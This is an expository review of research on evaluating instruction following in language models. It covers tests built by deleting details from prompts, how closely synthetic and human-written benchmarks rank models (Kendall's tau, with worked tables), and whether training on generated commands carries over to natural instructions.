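Tests that reword an instruction assume that all the versions mean the same thing. One language model wrote the versions, and another screened them for errors. In a trial, the screening model caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed prompts. The tests therefore measure how well models handle different phrasings of a clear request, which is a separate skill from noticing that a request is unclear.

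### Creating gaps on purpose

Controlled tests can include unclear instructions. A researcher can start from a complete instruction, delete one detail and keep the original as the standard for grading. Tamkin and colleagues did this with a single phrase, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues did it with whole fault reports. Because the researcher has both versions, they know what is missing and can check whether the model could do the task with full information. A simulated user can also answer the model's questions consistently. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) treats an instruction as a set of details, hides some of them and measures how much of the full set a model recovers with a limited number of questions.

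A prompt can still be a complete request after words are deleted from it. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the age range it becomes "Find me all users", a complete request for something else. They therefore ran agents on each shortened prompt several times and removed cases where the agents consistently completed a new task. They sorted the rest by whether the agents always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably worked out the missing detail.

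One test used 100 of the resulting tasks, which involve various software tools. Given three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once on 47% of them when it could not ask questions, and on 78% when it could ask a simulated user. With the complete prompts, it had succeeded on all of them. The 47% doesn't measure how much a typical omission lowers success, because the researchers deliberately filled half of the set with tasks that agents had always failed without the missing detail. The gain from asking is more informative because both conditions use the same tasks.

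Deleting information from benchmark questions is more realistic when it matches what people leave out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant. In 176 cases, the user's final question included information missing from the first. The first question lacked limits on scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, technical terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing benchmark questions. Removing even one kind could significantly lower scores on rubrics written for the complete question, although the claims in the answers remained about as well supported by their sources.

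To check whether the shortened questions were realistic, they asked GPT-4o to tell them apart from questions users had written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in the other, close to chance. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o may miss differences that people would notice, and three users are a small sample.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened fault reports with naturally incomplete ones and found that the natural reports contained more code, error messages, links and unfinished sentences. People had left out something important but included plenty of other detail, whereas GPT-4o had removed most kinds of detail from the shortened ones. The researchers did not use the natural reports in their experiments because, without complete versions, nobody could establish what information was missing.

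Deletion also creates mainly one kind of problem, missing information. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover requests with several valid readings. Researchers could create those too, by writing a request such as "Send a summary of the meeting on Friday" together with a clear version of each reading, as AmbiEnt does for statements. They could then check whether a model picks one reading, asks which is meant, or finds a response that satisfies both.

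Shared context is harder to reproduce. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) argues that people who leave details implicit are relying on the system to cooperate, and that their omissions reveal something about their intentions. The manager doesn't name the team because the assistant knows which one it is. If a researcher deletes the team's name from a complete instruction and gives the model no history, the model lacks information that the assistant may have had. Asking "Which team?" would do well on the test but annoy the manager. Researchers could supply old messages and calendars with the request, but they would have to guess which parts of the context the manager and assistant rely on.

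The method also assumes that the complete instruction expresses everything the person wants. The manager may want the summary because a colleague who missed the meeting has to make a decision on Monday. A good assistant who knew this would put the decision first, but the instruction never included the purpose, so no deletion can remove it and no checker based on the original text can test for it. Wen and colleagues also point out that users may not clearly know what they need when they first ask. The junior researchers wrote their final questions after reading an answer to the first, so they may have learned some of the added detail from that answer. For requests like these, the person who asked has to judge the response, and may only be able to do so after seeing it.

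## Do synthetic and natural benchmarks rank models alike?

The person who wrote a request may be the best judge of the response, but developers can't ask users to grade every new model. They compare models on benchmarks that are cheap to run and hope that the highest-scoring models are also the ones users would prefer. For this purpose, a benchmark can be artificial or too easy as long as it ranks the models as users would.

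### Counting reversed pairs

Researchers often measure concurrence, the correlation between two benchmarks' scores, with Kendall's tau (τ), which uses only the order of the scores. They take every pair of models and check whether the same one is ahead on both benchmarks. If C pairs have the same order and D pairs have opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings is (τ + 1) / 2, so a τ of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs are in the same order.

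The scores below are percentages from Sun and colleagues, who trained six kinds of model to translate English sentences into a formal notation, then tested them in several ways.

| Approach | GeoQuery, random test | COGS, longer sentences | COGS, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 92.5 | 37.9 | 82.9 |
| BART | 89.2 | 34.1 | 78.6 |
| Transformer | 82.3 | 28.7 | 56.1 |
| Neural-BTG | 79.0 | 20.5 | 2.8 |
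| Two-directional LSTM | 78.9 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| One-directional LSTM | 74.0 | 20.7 | 21.3 |

The six approaches form 15 pairs. Neural-BTG is ahead of both LSTMs on GeoQuery but behind both on the longer COGS sentences. The other 13 pairs are in the same order on both, so τ is (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73. On the new combinations in COGS, the bottom three approaches are in the opposite order from GeoQuery. This reverses three pairs and lowers τ to (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.60.

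With so few approaches, each reversed pair lowers τ by 0.13. Neural-BTG leads the two-directional LSTM on GeoQuery by only 0.1 points, while that LSTM's score varied by about four points between training runs. If the LSTM had scored higher, the two values would have been 0.87 and 0.73.

### Four datasets and 18 tests

Sun and colleagues examined whether tests of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, agree. They used two datasets generated by programs, SCAN and COGS, and two written by people, GeoQuery (questions about US geography) and Spider (questions to many different databases). They divided these into training and test items in 18 ways, called splits. Some splits were random, while others reserved longer items or particular combinations for testing.

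T5 and BART were pretrained on large amounts of text. The transformer and the LSTMs started from scratch, and Neural-BTG was designed for this kind of problem. The researchers trained and tested every approach on every split, then calculated τ for all 153 pairs of splits.

| Pair of splits | Number of pairs | Average τ | Pairs with τ of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 28 | 0.54 | 7 |
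| Both synthetic | 45 | 0.22 | 1 |
| One of each | 80 | 0.19 | 2 |

Even a perfect match between two tests would not give a τ of 1 here, because training involves random choices. A number called a seed fixes those choices, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. When Sun and colleagues compared runs on the same split with different seeds, the average τ was 0.76. They call this self-concurrence and treat it as an upper limit. Compared with that limit, 0.54 is fairly good agreement, but 0.19 is still very low.

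Synthetic tests have low average agreement in the table, both with each other and with natural ones, but this may have more to do with SCAN than with synthetic data in general. Eight of the ten synthetic splits come from SCAN, so SCAN is involved in 44 of the 45 synthetic pairs and 64 of the 80 mixed ones. It is also the only one of the four datasets in which the output is a series of movements instead of a formal version of a sentence's meaning. COGS is synthetic too, yet it had the highest average agreement with the other datasets, at 0.36. GeoQuery and Spider both have database queries as outputs and use the same four kinds of split, which could explain some of their agreement.

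Some of the SCAN scores are also too low to rank most of the approaches. When "jump" appeared in training only by itself, T5 got 95% of the test commands right and none of the others got more than 0.4%, so ten of the 15 pairs compare two approaches that both failed. Sun and colleagues checked whether very easy or very hard tests had distorted their results, and found almost no correlation (0.026) between average scores and concurrence. This is only partly reassuring, because if scores near 0% and near 100% both make rankings unstable, the two effects could cancel out in a simple correlation.

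The researchers also asked whether two tests agree when they define generalization the same way. The average τ was 0.32 between splits of different datasets made by the same method, and 0.38 between splits of the same dataset made by different methods. The source of the data therefore mattered more than the type of generalization, but the difference was small.

The problem is clearer in tests on longer items, where the four datasets' rankings agreed at only 0.16 on average. The one-directional LSTM ranked first on SCAN's longer commands but fifth on GeoQuery's longer questions. The transformer got none of those SCAN commands right but came third on GeoQuery. If both tests measured a general ability to handle longer inputs, the rankings should have been much closer.

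Vocabulary explains some of the differences. Sun and colleagues replaced certain words in COGS with invented strings of alternating consonants and vowels but kept the sentence structure. On new combinations, T5 fell from 82.9% to 50.0% and BART from 78.6% to 44.5%. The transformer rose from 56.1% to 57.6% and moved from third place to first. T5 and BART had seen the original words before, so their lead came partly from knowing the words rather than combining them better. They may also have had trouble with the unusual strings.

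### Building a synthetic benchmark that agrees

An earlier study, *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021), reached a more encouraging conclusion. It introduced the measure of concurrence that Sun and colleagues later used, and compared 32 benchmarks using 20 approaches published between 2016 and 2020, ten of them pretrained. In each benchmark, the model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. The researchers trained each approach separately for each benchmark, as Sun and colleagues later did.

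Six benchmarks with questions written by people ranked approaches similarly, with τ between 0.69 and 0.94. One of them, DROP, requires counting and arithmetic, and another, HotpotQA, requires combining facts from several places. Approaches that did well on these also tended to do well on SQuAD, which has simpler questions about Wikipedia passages.

The existing synthetic tests did much worse. In bAbI, a program simulates people moving around and handling objects, then describes the events in short sentences and asks, for example, where Mary is. On the simplest task, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%, so their scores could not be used to rank them. The other two were versions of the pretrained model SpanBERT. The larger version scored 61%, although it had the second-highest score on SQuAD. On the other ten bAbI tasks, many scores were either nearly perfect or close to what guessing would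 give.

Liu, Lee and colleagues then tried to find out what a synthetic benchmark needs to agree with SQuAD. They started with a very simple one. A program fills a passage with 150 random words, chooses one as the answer and copies it along with up to ten of the words around it. In the copy, the program blanks out the answer, replaces some of the other words with related ones, shuffles them slightly and drops about a fifth. The model has to find the missing word, which it can do by looking for a part of the passage with similar words.

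Next, they built a benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts such as "Mae Jemison – employer – NASA". Each passage strings together 50 facts, and the question is one of these facts with an element missing. A program picks at random among different names for the same thing, so "place of birth" might become "birthplace" and Decatur might become "The River City". It sometimes turns a relation around, from employer to employee, or replaces a name with a category, such as "space agency" for NASA, but the passages are still not normal English.

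Each group of ten approaches forms 45 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs are in the opposite order from SQuAD, based on the published scores.

| Synthetic benchmark | Not pretrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 5 reversed (τ = 0.78) | 28 reversed (τ = −0.24) |
| Wikidata | 5 reversed (τ = 0.78) | 4 reversed (τ = 0.82) |

Matching similar words was enough to reproduce most of the SQuAD ranking for the older approaches, but not for the pretrained ones. RoBERTa-large scored 87.0% on SQuAD but only 0.5% on the random words. A score that low may mean that training failed, since the researchers tried only the settings used for SQuAD and five random alternatives. The pretrained approaches still ranked differently than on SQuAD when the researchers used real Wikipedia passages with the same kind of question, so the missing sentence structure doesn't fully explain the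 difference.

The Wikidata benchmark ranked both groups well, with a τ of about 0.86 across all 20 approaches. Liu, Lee and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps here because it teaches models how words and relations are connected, such as that NASA is a space agency. To test part of this explanation, they gave every person, place and relation a single name. All the approaches then scored nearly 100%, so the benchmark could no longer rank them.

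Looking at the two groups separately is important because 100 of the 190 pairs compare a pretrained approach with a non-pretrained one. A benchmark that ranked every pretrained approach above every non-pretrained one, but ordered the approaches within each group at random, would still have a τ of about 0.53.

How a benchmark's items are selected also affects how it ranks models. ReCoRD, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions generated from news articles, excludes every question that a strong model without pretraining had answered correctly. Models weaker than that one ranked differently on ReCoRD than on SQuAD, while stronger models ranked similarly on both. AdvancedIF contains only prompts that a model had failed, so it could also rank weaker models differently than other benchmarks do.

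### Why the two studies can both be right

Liu, Lee and colleagues used each benchmark's standard training and test split, so the test items resembled the training items. Most of Sun and colleagues' splits deliberately made the test items different from the training items, and many approaches then failed almost completely or gave results that varied between runs. The 20 question-answering approaches also vary more in quality than one would expect among six. When models differ greatly in ability, even a rough test can rank most of them correctly.

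Sun and colleagues measured how well existing datasets agreed, whereas Liu, Lee and colleagues designed the Wikidata benchmark to agree with SQuAD after finding that bAbI did not. Their result shows that generated text in unnatural English can reproduce a ranking from natural questions. It doesn't show that a typical synthetic benchmark will, and most of the existing ones in both studies did not. The Wikidata benchmark might also stop agreeing with SQuAD for newer models with strengths that it doesn't test.

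These approaches are all old, and researchers trained each one for its task. People now use the same general-purpose model for many tasks without further training. We therefore can't use the τ values from these studies to judge how well IFEval or RELIC ranks current models, and the reported correlation between those two benchmarks is weak evidence.

### Changing who writes the test

Comparing existing datasets leaves many differences uncontrolled, so another option is to produce two versions of the same test. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, following the rules given to the human writers. CondaQA tests whether models understand what a negated statement implies. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns, except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether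 he could still use the guitar. An edited passage changes what survived, which changes the answer.

A language model can write questions that have no correct answer, so one of the researchers checked which questions and edits were valid. Three people then answered each valid question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least two of the three agreed. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA and, for DROP, a score for how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, both in percent.

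| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions. On DROP, the average gain was about 21 points, but the ranking stayed the same (τ = 1). On CondaQA, the average gain was about 7 points, but six of the ten model pairs changed order (τ = −0.2), and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. We therefore can't tell from the size of the score gain alone whether a generated test ranks models the same way as the original.

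Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even just for comparing models. Their evidence is limited, with only five models and small samples. The CondaQA percentages for human-written questions are consistent with a set of 116 questions, which would put GPT-4o and Qwen one question apart. Some of the reversed pairs could easily be due to chance.

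The gain on DROP may also have a simpler explanation than a lack of human creativity. The original writers had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer. Gill and colleagues did not set this condition for GPT-4-Turbo, so only the human questions went through this extra filter for difficulty. Even so, a group of language researchers often preferred the generated questions to the human ones for following the rules.

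Translation is another way to vary a test's text while keeping its purpose. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, adapted IFEval to 30 languages. They also replaced unsuitable content. A story about a child at Thanksgiving became one about Diwali for Indian readers, and they changed instructions about capital letters for Chinese, which has none. For Arabic, Chinese, Malay, Spanish and Yoruba, they also kept a version made by machine translation alone.

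According to the abstract, machine-translated prompts underestimate accuracy by 7–22%, but the gaps in the detailed results are mostly smaller. They were minimal in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models passed an average of 22.13% of the localized prompts and 19.77% of the machine-translated ones. The effect was larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose Yoruba score was 7.1% lower with machine translation. An effect that varies this much between models can change their ranking, but the paper does not report how well the rankings agree.

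The comparison also doesn't show why the scores differ, because Zeng and colleagues corrected translation errors and adapted cultural references in the same version. If a prompt requires a certain keyword ten times and the translated keyword no longer fits the rest of the request, a good response can fail even though the model might have no trouble with the language or the culture. A third version, with corrected translations but the original American content, would separate the two effects.

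*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares how 29 models rank on tests originally written in Swedish and on substitutes from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. The rankings agreed closely for Swedish exam questions, mostly in science and medicine (τ = 0.89), but much less for facts about Swedish culture (τ = 0.51). A substitute can evidently rank models well when it covers the same kind of knowledge, but a model that knows more science doesn't necessarily know more about Sweden.

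### Checkers, rubrics and human preference

For instruction following, the practical question is whether models that satisfy a checker also produce responses that people like. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, combined IFEval with their own benchmark, AlignEval, which scores models on how well they judge other models' responses. For 23 models, the combined ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Spearman's correlation compares the models' positions instead of counting reversed pairs, and it usually comes out higher than τ. The result is impressive for a method that needs no new human grading, but it doesn't show how well IFEval would do by itself.

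*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses statistics to reduce many benchmarks to eight skills, and compares these with Arena ratings for 13 models. The average of the eight skills correlated with the ratings, but the instruction-following skill matched them less well. The paper's explanation is that voters can reward this skill only when a prompt calls for it. For example, someone who asks for a joke won't find out that one of the models ignores word limits.

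*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares IFEval and IFBench with a test made up of translation requests with added conditions, such as keeping the structure of a data file, using a supplied list of terms or writing in a formal style. Programs check most of the conditions, and an LLM judge uses a rubric to grade style and the use of background information. A response gets zero if it breaks any condition that a program checks, however good its style is.

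Across 15 models, Spearman's correlation with the translation test was 0.92 for IFEval and 0.87 for IFBench. In terms of reversed pairs, IFEval and the translation test disagreed on 11 of 105. But as with RELIC, general ability may account for much of the agreement, since the models range from one with 0.8 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the eight best models on the translation test, the correlations fall to 0.65 and 0.55, calculated from the published scores. (The paper's introduction gives 0.67 and 0.52.)

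Part of this fall is expected, because removing the weakest models leaves smaller differences to detect. Eight models are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, the true correlation behind the observed 0.65 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.93. Still, most people use rankings to choose among leading models, and the overall figure of 0.92 gives too much confidence for that purpose.

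Specialized training can break the connection between scores on the two tests, as Hy-MT2 7B shows. Its developers trained it for translation, and it came third on the translation test with 83.1%. The 1.8-billion-parameter version scored 69.4% on that test, yet both versions scored 35.3% on IFBench.

Unequal practice can also affect how models rank, even when they have no lasting difference in ability. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings became much more consistent after each model practised on the task through reinforcement learning. Unequal practice on IFEval's types of constraint could similarly distort comparisons between IFEval and tests with less familiar instructions.

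The agreement can even reverse when researchers compare training methods instead of different models. Yoon and colleagues' experiments cover six versions of Qwen3-1.7B, including the original. Constraint satisfaction on IFBench and an LLM judge's quality score rank 11 of the 15 pairs in opposite order, with one tie (τ = −0.53). Yoon and colleagues included some of these versions because they went wrong, so this is an extreme case. But it shows why a developer who uses a checker to choose a training method can't rely on a high correlation across different models.

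### Similar rankings, different causes

Two tests can rank models in the same order even if the models fail them for different reasons. Suppose three models pass 90%, 70% and 50% of the items on a grammar test and fail the rest because they lose track of long derivations. They might have the same pass rates on a set of emails, but fail those because they misjudge the tone. The rank correlation τ would be 1, but a tool that tracked derivations would not improve their email results.

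In Liu, Lee and colleagues' results, for example, the benchmarks built from random words and from Wikidata facts ranked the ten approaches without pretraining in equally close agreement with SQuAD. Yet the random-word test needs only a search for similar words, while the Wikidata test often requires knowing that two names refer to the same thing. The values of τ alone could not have revealed this difference. The researchers saw it when they added the pretrained approaches, and they could interpret it because they knew exactly what each generated question required.

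Rankings also hide grading errors that affect all models equally. If a checker rejected a random tenth of every model's correct responses, the test would still be useful for choosing a model, but a developer who studied the failures would waste time on correct responses.

Low agreement is no easier to interpret, because it may come from random seeds, scores near zero, unequal practice, a filter that removed easy items, or a real difference in the abilities the tests require. To find the cause, researchers have to change one of these at a time and see whether the rankings agree more, as Sun and colleagues did with the words in COGS.

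## Do findings from synthetic instructions carry over to natural ones?

Researchers hope to carry over more than model rankings from synthetic tests to natural ones. They may train a model on generated instructions and expect it to follow instructions from people. They may improve a model's design on a synthetic benchmark and expect the new design to do better on ordinary text too. Or they may discover what causes success or failure on generated instructions and expect the same cause to matter in English.

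Good performance can carry over to natural instructions even when a causal finding does not. A robot trained on generated commands such as "put the mug on the tray" might cope well with people's own wording, even if the property that made some generated commands hard makes no difference to human ones. To show that a causal finding carries over, researchers have to vary the same property in both settings and see the same effect.

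### Training on generated commands

*Unnatural Language Processing* (Marzoev, Madden and colleagues, 2020) used BabyAI, a simulated grid where an agent moves around and handles coloured objects. A grammar generates about 40,000 different commands, such as "put a yellow box next to a gray door". The researchers also showed crowdworkers videos of the agent and asked for instructions that would produce the same behaviour. One worker, who like the others never saw the generated commands, wrote, "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door".

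The agent learned only from generated commands. When it received a human command, the language model BERT converted the command into a vector (a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning). A program then looked for the generated command with the most similar vector, and the agent carried out that one instead. If x is the human command, π(x) the nearest generated one and g the agent's behaviour, the whole system is

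f(x) = g(π(x))

The search follows the grammar to avoid comparing the natural instruction with every possible command. For "I want the dark blue crate adjacent to the opening", it first chooses the pattern "put the … next to …" and then fills in the two objects. Whole-sentence vectors sometimes failed to distinguish a red ball and a yellow door from a yellow ball and a red door, so Marzoev and colleagues also tried comparing the noun phrases separately.

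| Training | How the agent handled human commands | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated commands | Read them directly | 56 |
| Generated commands | Read them as BERT vectors | 54 |
| Generated commands | Used the nearest generated command | 59 |
| Generated commands | Same, with noun phrases also compared | 63 |
| Generated plus 2,048 human commands | Read them directly | 59 |

The mapping helped more than the 2,048 human examples did. But the agent succeeded 56% of the time without either, so most of its success did not depend on the mapping. The remaining failures could come from a bad match, a navigation error or an unclear instruction. Running the same tasks with the original generated commands would help distinguish these causes.

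Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) gave an agent human commands without first mapping them to generated ones in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. The agent moved around a simulated room with three movable objects, a bed and a tray. Every training command followed one template, as in "Put a train on the bed". The human commands included "Move the train toy onto the bed" and "Keep the cup in atub". The template commands used 19 different words, and the human commands used 180.

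The best agent succeeded on 98% of the template commands and 70% of the human ones, compared with 17% for placing an object at random. It used BERT and had trained on commands with occasional typing errors. The same design trained without those errors scored only 43% on human commands. The template scores didn't reflect this difference, since every design scored between 97% and 99% on those commands but between 36% and 70% on human ones.

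Five people who tried to follow the human commands succeeded 69% of the time, about as often as the best agent. Some commands were unclear, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when any of the objects could be a toy. Hill and colleagues probably made this worse by showing the people who wrote the commands a room with only one movable object, which gave them no reason to distinguish it from others. People would probably do better with commands written for the scene in front of them.

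An agent's success on natural commands is also weak evidence that it follows instructions if it could succeed without them. *ManipScope* (2026) describes tests of robot-control models on a task of arranging blocks by size. Ten trained models moved the smallest block first in 193 of 200 runs with the usual instructions, in 182 when asked for the largest block, and in 164 with no instruction. Another model, X-VLA, had learned its tasks from short task names. It completed two of them in 28 and 16 of 30 attempts when given those names, but in 9 and 0 when given natural-language instructions.

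### The language gap and the logical gap

Human instructions can differ from generated ones in their wording or in what they request. Yin, Wieting and colleagues (2021), in *On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser*, call these differences the language gap and the logical gap. They studied systems that turn questions into database queries. There is a language gap when a grammar produces "State in US and that has the largest area" and a person would ask the same thing as "What is the biggest state in US?" There is a logical gap when the grammar can produce "Paper by Jane" but no request for papers written jointly by Peter and Jane. Rewording the generated questions cannot close the logical gap, because it doesn't change what they request.

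Yin and colleagues take the distinction from *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing* (2019), which compared ways of collecting training data. Systems trained on generated questions that people had reworded were 51.3% accurate on average. When people instead matched real questions to generated ones with the same meaning, accuracy rose to 70.6%. Systems trained on real questions with hand-written queries reached 84.9%.

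In their own system, Yin and colleagues had a language model reword the generated questions. Without human-labelled examples, the system correctly answered 75.5% of real questions about academic papers and 74.1% of those about US geography. The same kind of system trained on labelled real questions scored 79.7% and 81.9%.

To examine the logical gap, they split the real questions by whether their query pattern occurred in the generated data. In one analysis of the questions about papers, accuracy was 82.2% when the pattern occurred and 50.2% when it did not. For geography, it was 82.0% and 37.6%. The questions with missing patterns were also worded less like the generated text, so the language gap may account for part of the difference.

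Generating more questions covers more patterns, but many of them are questions nobody would ask, such as which mountain's elevation equals the length of the Colorado River. When Yin and colleagues quadrupled the number of question types kept at each level of complexity, accuracy on geography questions fell from 72.8% to 67.9%, though scores varied by several points between training runs.

Marzoev and colleagues' method can close only the language gap, because it relies on the grammar containing a command with the right meaning. Similarly, rewording the prompts in a benchmark such as IFEval makes their language more natural but does not add constraints such as being encouraging to a yoga student.

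*From Templates to Natural Language* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) reports a more recent test in which every task had both a generated and a human instruction. Language models had to write code that arranges washers, screws and other parts on a grid. After Llama 3.3 70B was trained on generated instructions alone, its success rate on human instructions rose from 11% to 78% for simple arrangements, but only from 7% to 15% for arrangements with repeated objects.

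Kranti and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ambiguous references, since "the bridge" could mean any of several identical bridges. But people succeeded on 76% of the repetitive arrangements, so most of the instructions were clear enough to follow. People also described these arrangements as groups of parts, which may have caused trouble for the models even when the meaning was clear. GPT-4o scored 31%, higher than any of the trained models, although it saw only a few examples in its prompt.

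Training on synthetic material can carry over well to natural requests when it covers the skills they require. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes an image generator trained further on scenes of only coloured shapes. Human raters preferred its images to the original model's in 71.6% of comparisons on natural prompts. On the GenEval benchmark, it beat a version trained on prompts about real objects, mostly because it was better at placing and counting objects, skills it had learned from the coloured shapes.

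### From SCAN to translation

A better score on SCAN might come from a better design or from one that happens to suit SCAN. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) tested this by evaluating modified transformers on both SCAN and translation.

They borrowed two ideas from an older kind of network that does better on SCAN. One was a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much each layer draws on other words. The other was to favour nearby words, which they tried in three ways: replacing the usual mechanism with one that uses only neighbouring words, cutting off anything beyond a fixed distance, and letting the model learn how much distance should matter.

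The table shows accuracy on the SCAN test where "jump" appears only by itself in training, and the BLEU score for German–English translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Design | SCAN "jump" (%) | German–English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.4 | 34.64 |
| Gate | 17.2 | 34.28 |
| Gate, neighbouring words only | 25.7 | 33.44 |
| Gate, fixed distance | 33.6 | 34.32 |
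| Gate, learned distance | 43.0 | 34.66 |

All four changes helped on SCAN, but three made translation slightly worse and the fourth made no real difference to it. Someone who had looked only at SCAN would have recommended any of them.

Chaabouni and colleagues then tested the design with learned distance on languages with much less training data. It improved translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala by 3.6% to 13.1%, depending on the language and direction. The absolute gains were small because the starting scores were very low. The 13.1% gain, for English to Nepali, was from 4.43 to 5.01 BLEU. The design with a fixed distance did worse than the ordinary transformer in all four directions, even though it had scored ten times as high on SCAN.

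They also built a French counterpart to the "jump" test. Some French adjectives come before the noun, as in "nouvelle réponse" (new response), and others come after it, as in "réponse spécifique" (specific response). The researchers chose eight nouns and removed training sentences until each noun appeared with only one adjective. The test sentences paired these nouns with adjectives that go on the other side of the noun. The new design produced the right noun and adjective 14% more often, in relative terms, than the ordinary transformer.

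This measure can penalize good translations. For "a good solution", the ordinary transformer wrote "une solution adéquate" instead of "une bonne solution". A reader might accept that, but it counts as a failure because the adjective is different. The choice of "adéquate" is also revealing because it goes after the noun, the only position in which the model had seen an adjective with "solution".

The improvement therefore carried over to a natural test built to resemble SCAN and to translation with little data, but not with plenty of data. Bastings and colleagues suggest that one reason SCAN scores can mislead is that a model can do well by translating the command word by word, a strategy that fails when the right output depends on other words in the sentence. The results for Nepali and Sinhala may also have a different cause from those for French, because favouring nearby words could help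 a model avoid learning accidental patterns from a small dataset.

### How many rules a model has to see

Zhang, Wang and Charton extended a causal claim from artificial instructions to natural ones over three versions of a study. In the first, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), they examined whether a model learns to follow new instructions by seeing many different instructions or many examples of each.

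Each instruction is a rule for replacing letters. Take the rule iss → art and the word "mississippi". The letters "iss" occur twice, but the rule applies only to the first occurrence:

m + **iss** + issippi → m + **art** + issippi = martissippi

A model that replaced both would write "martartippi", which is wrong. If the letters do not occur, as in "canada", the model should copy the word unchanged.

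Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on one million examples each, divided equally among a number of rules that varied from model to model. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules that had not appeared in training. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did. Training on 100,000 rules succeeded with only ten examples of each, whereas training on 250 rules failed even with 4,000 examples of each.

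The experiment is strong because the total number of training examples was fixed, so the models that succeeded had no more data than the others and had fewer examples of each rule. The exact turning point is less certain. The papers place it at either about 400 or about 500 rules, and it could well differ for another model or task.

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all alike. In another experiment, all the training rules used strings with a heavily repeated structure, such as "aaabbbccc". The models learned to apply new rules of that kind but scored zero on less restricted ones. Adding rules with a second kind of structure did not help. When three kinds were mixed, models trained on 500 rules still failed, but those trained on 5,000 did well.

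In the first version of the study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that artificial rules may leave out the effects of language and of what a model has already learned. They partly addressed this with Llama 2, which had already learned to replace text. They gave it English sentences in which it had to replace a word and encrypt the new word by shifting its letters through the alphabet. Training on more rules helped on this task too.

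### The same claim about code and general instructions

In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 20,000 examples, replacing some of the coding problems with general requests from a dataset called Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The average also includes stricter versions of the two tests.

| Coding examples | General examples | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of four tests |
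|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 62.2 | 75.7 | 64.2 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 67.1 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 66.2 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.6 | 73.9 | 64.5 |

The average score improved most with 2,000 general examples, but the benefit had almost disappeared at 5,000. Nearly all of the gain at 2,000 came from HumanEval and its stricter version. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 62.2% to 68.3% means the model solved ten more. A second model, CodeQwen-7B, also did best with 2,000 general examples, which makes it less likely that the peak is an accident.

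*ONLY-IF* (2024), the latest of the three versions, reports that one mixture of 20,000 examples beat 75,000 coding examples. The margin was only 0.7 points, and the data was not the only difference. According to an earlier version, the runs with 75,000 examples updated all of the model's weights instead of training a small addition to them.

*ONLY-IF* also tests general instruction tuning with Mistral-7B. The starting dataset, UltraInteract, consists mainly of mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The model scored 25.3% on IFEval after training on 20,000 of these problems and 24.7% after training on 80,000. When half of the 20,000 came from OpenOrca, a broader collection of instructions, the score rose to 43.9%. With Alpaca instead of OpenOrca, it was 36.4%.

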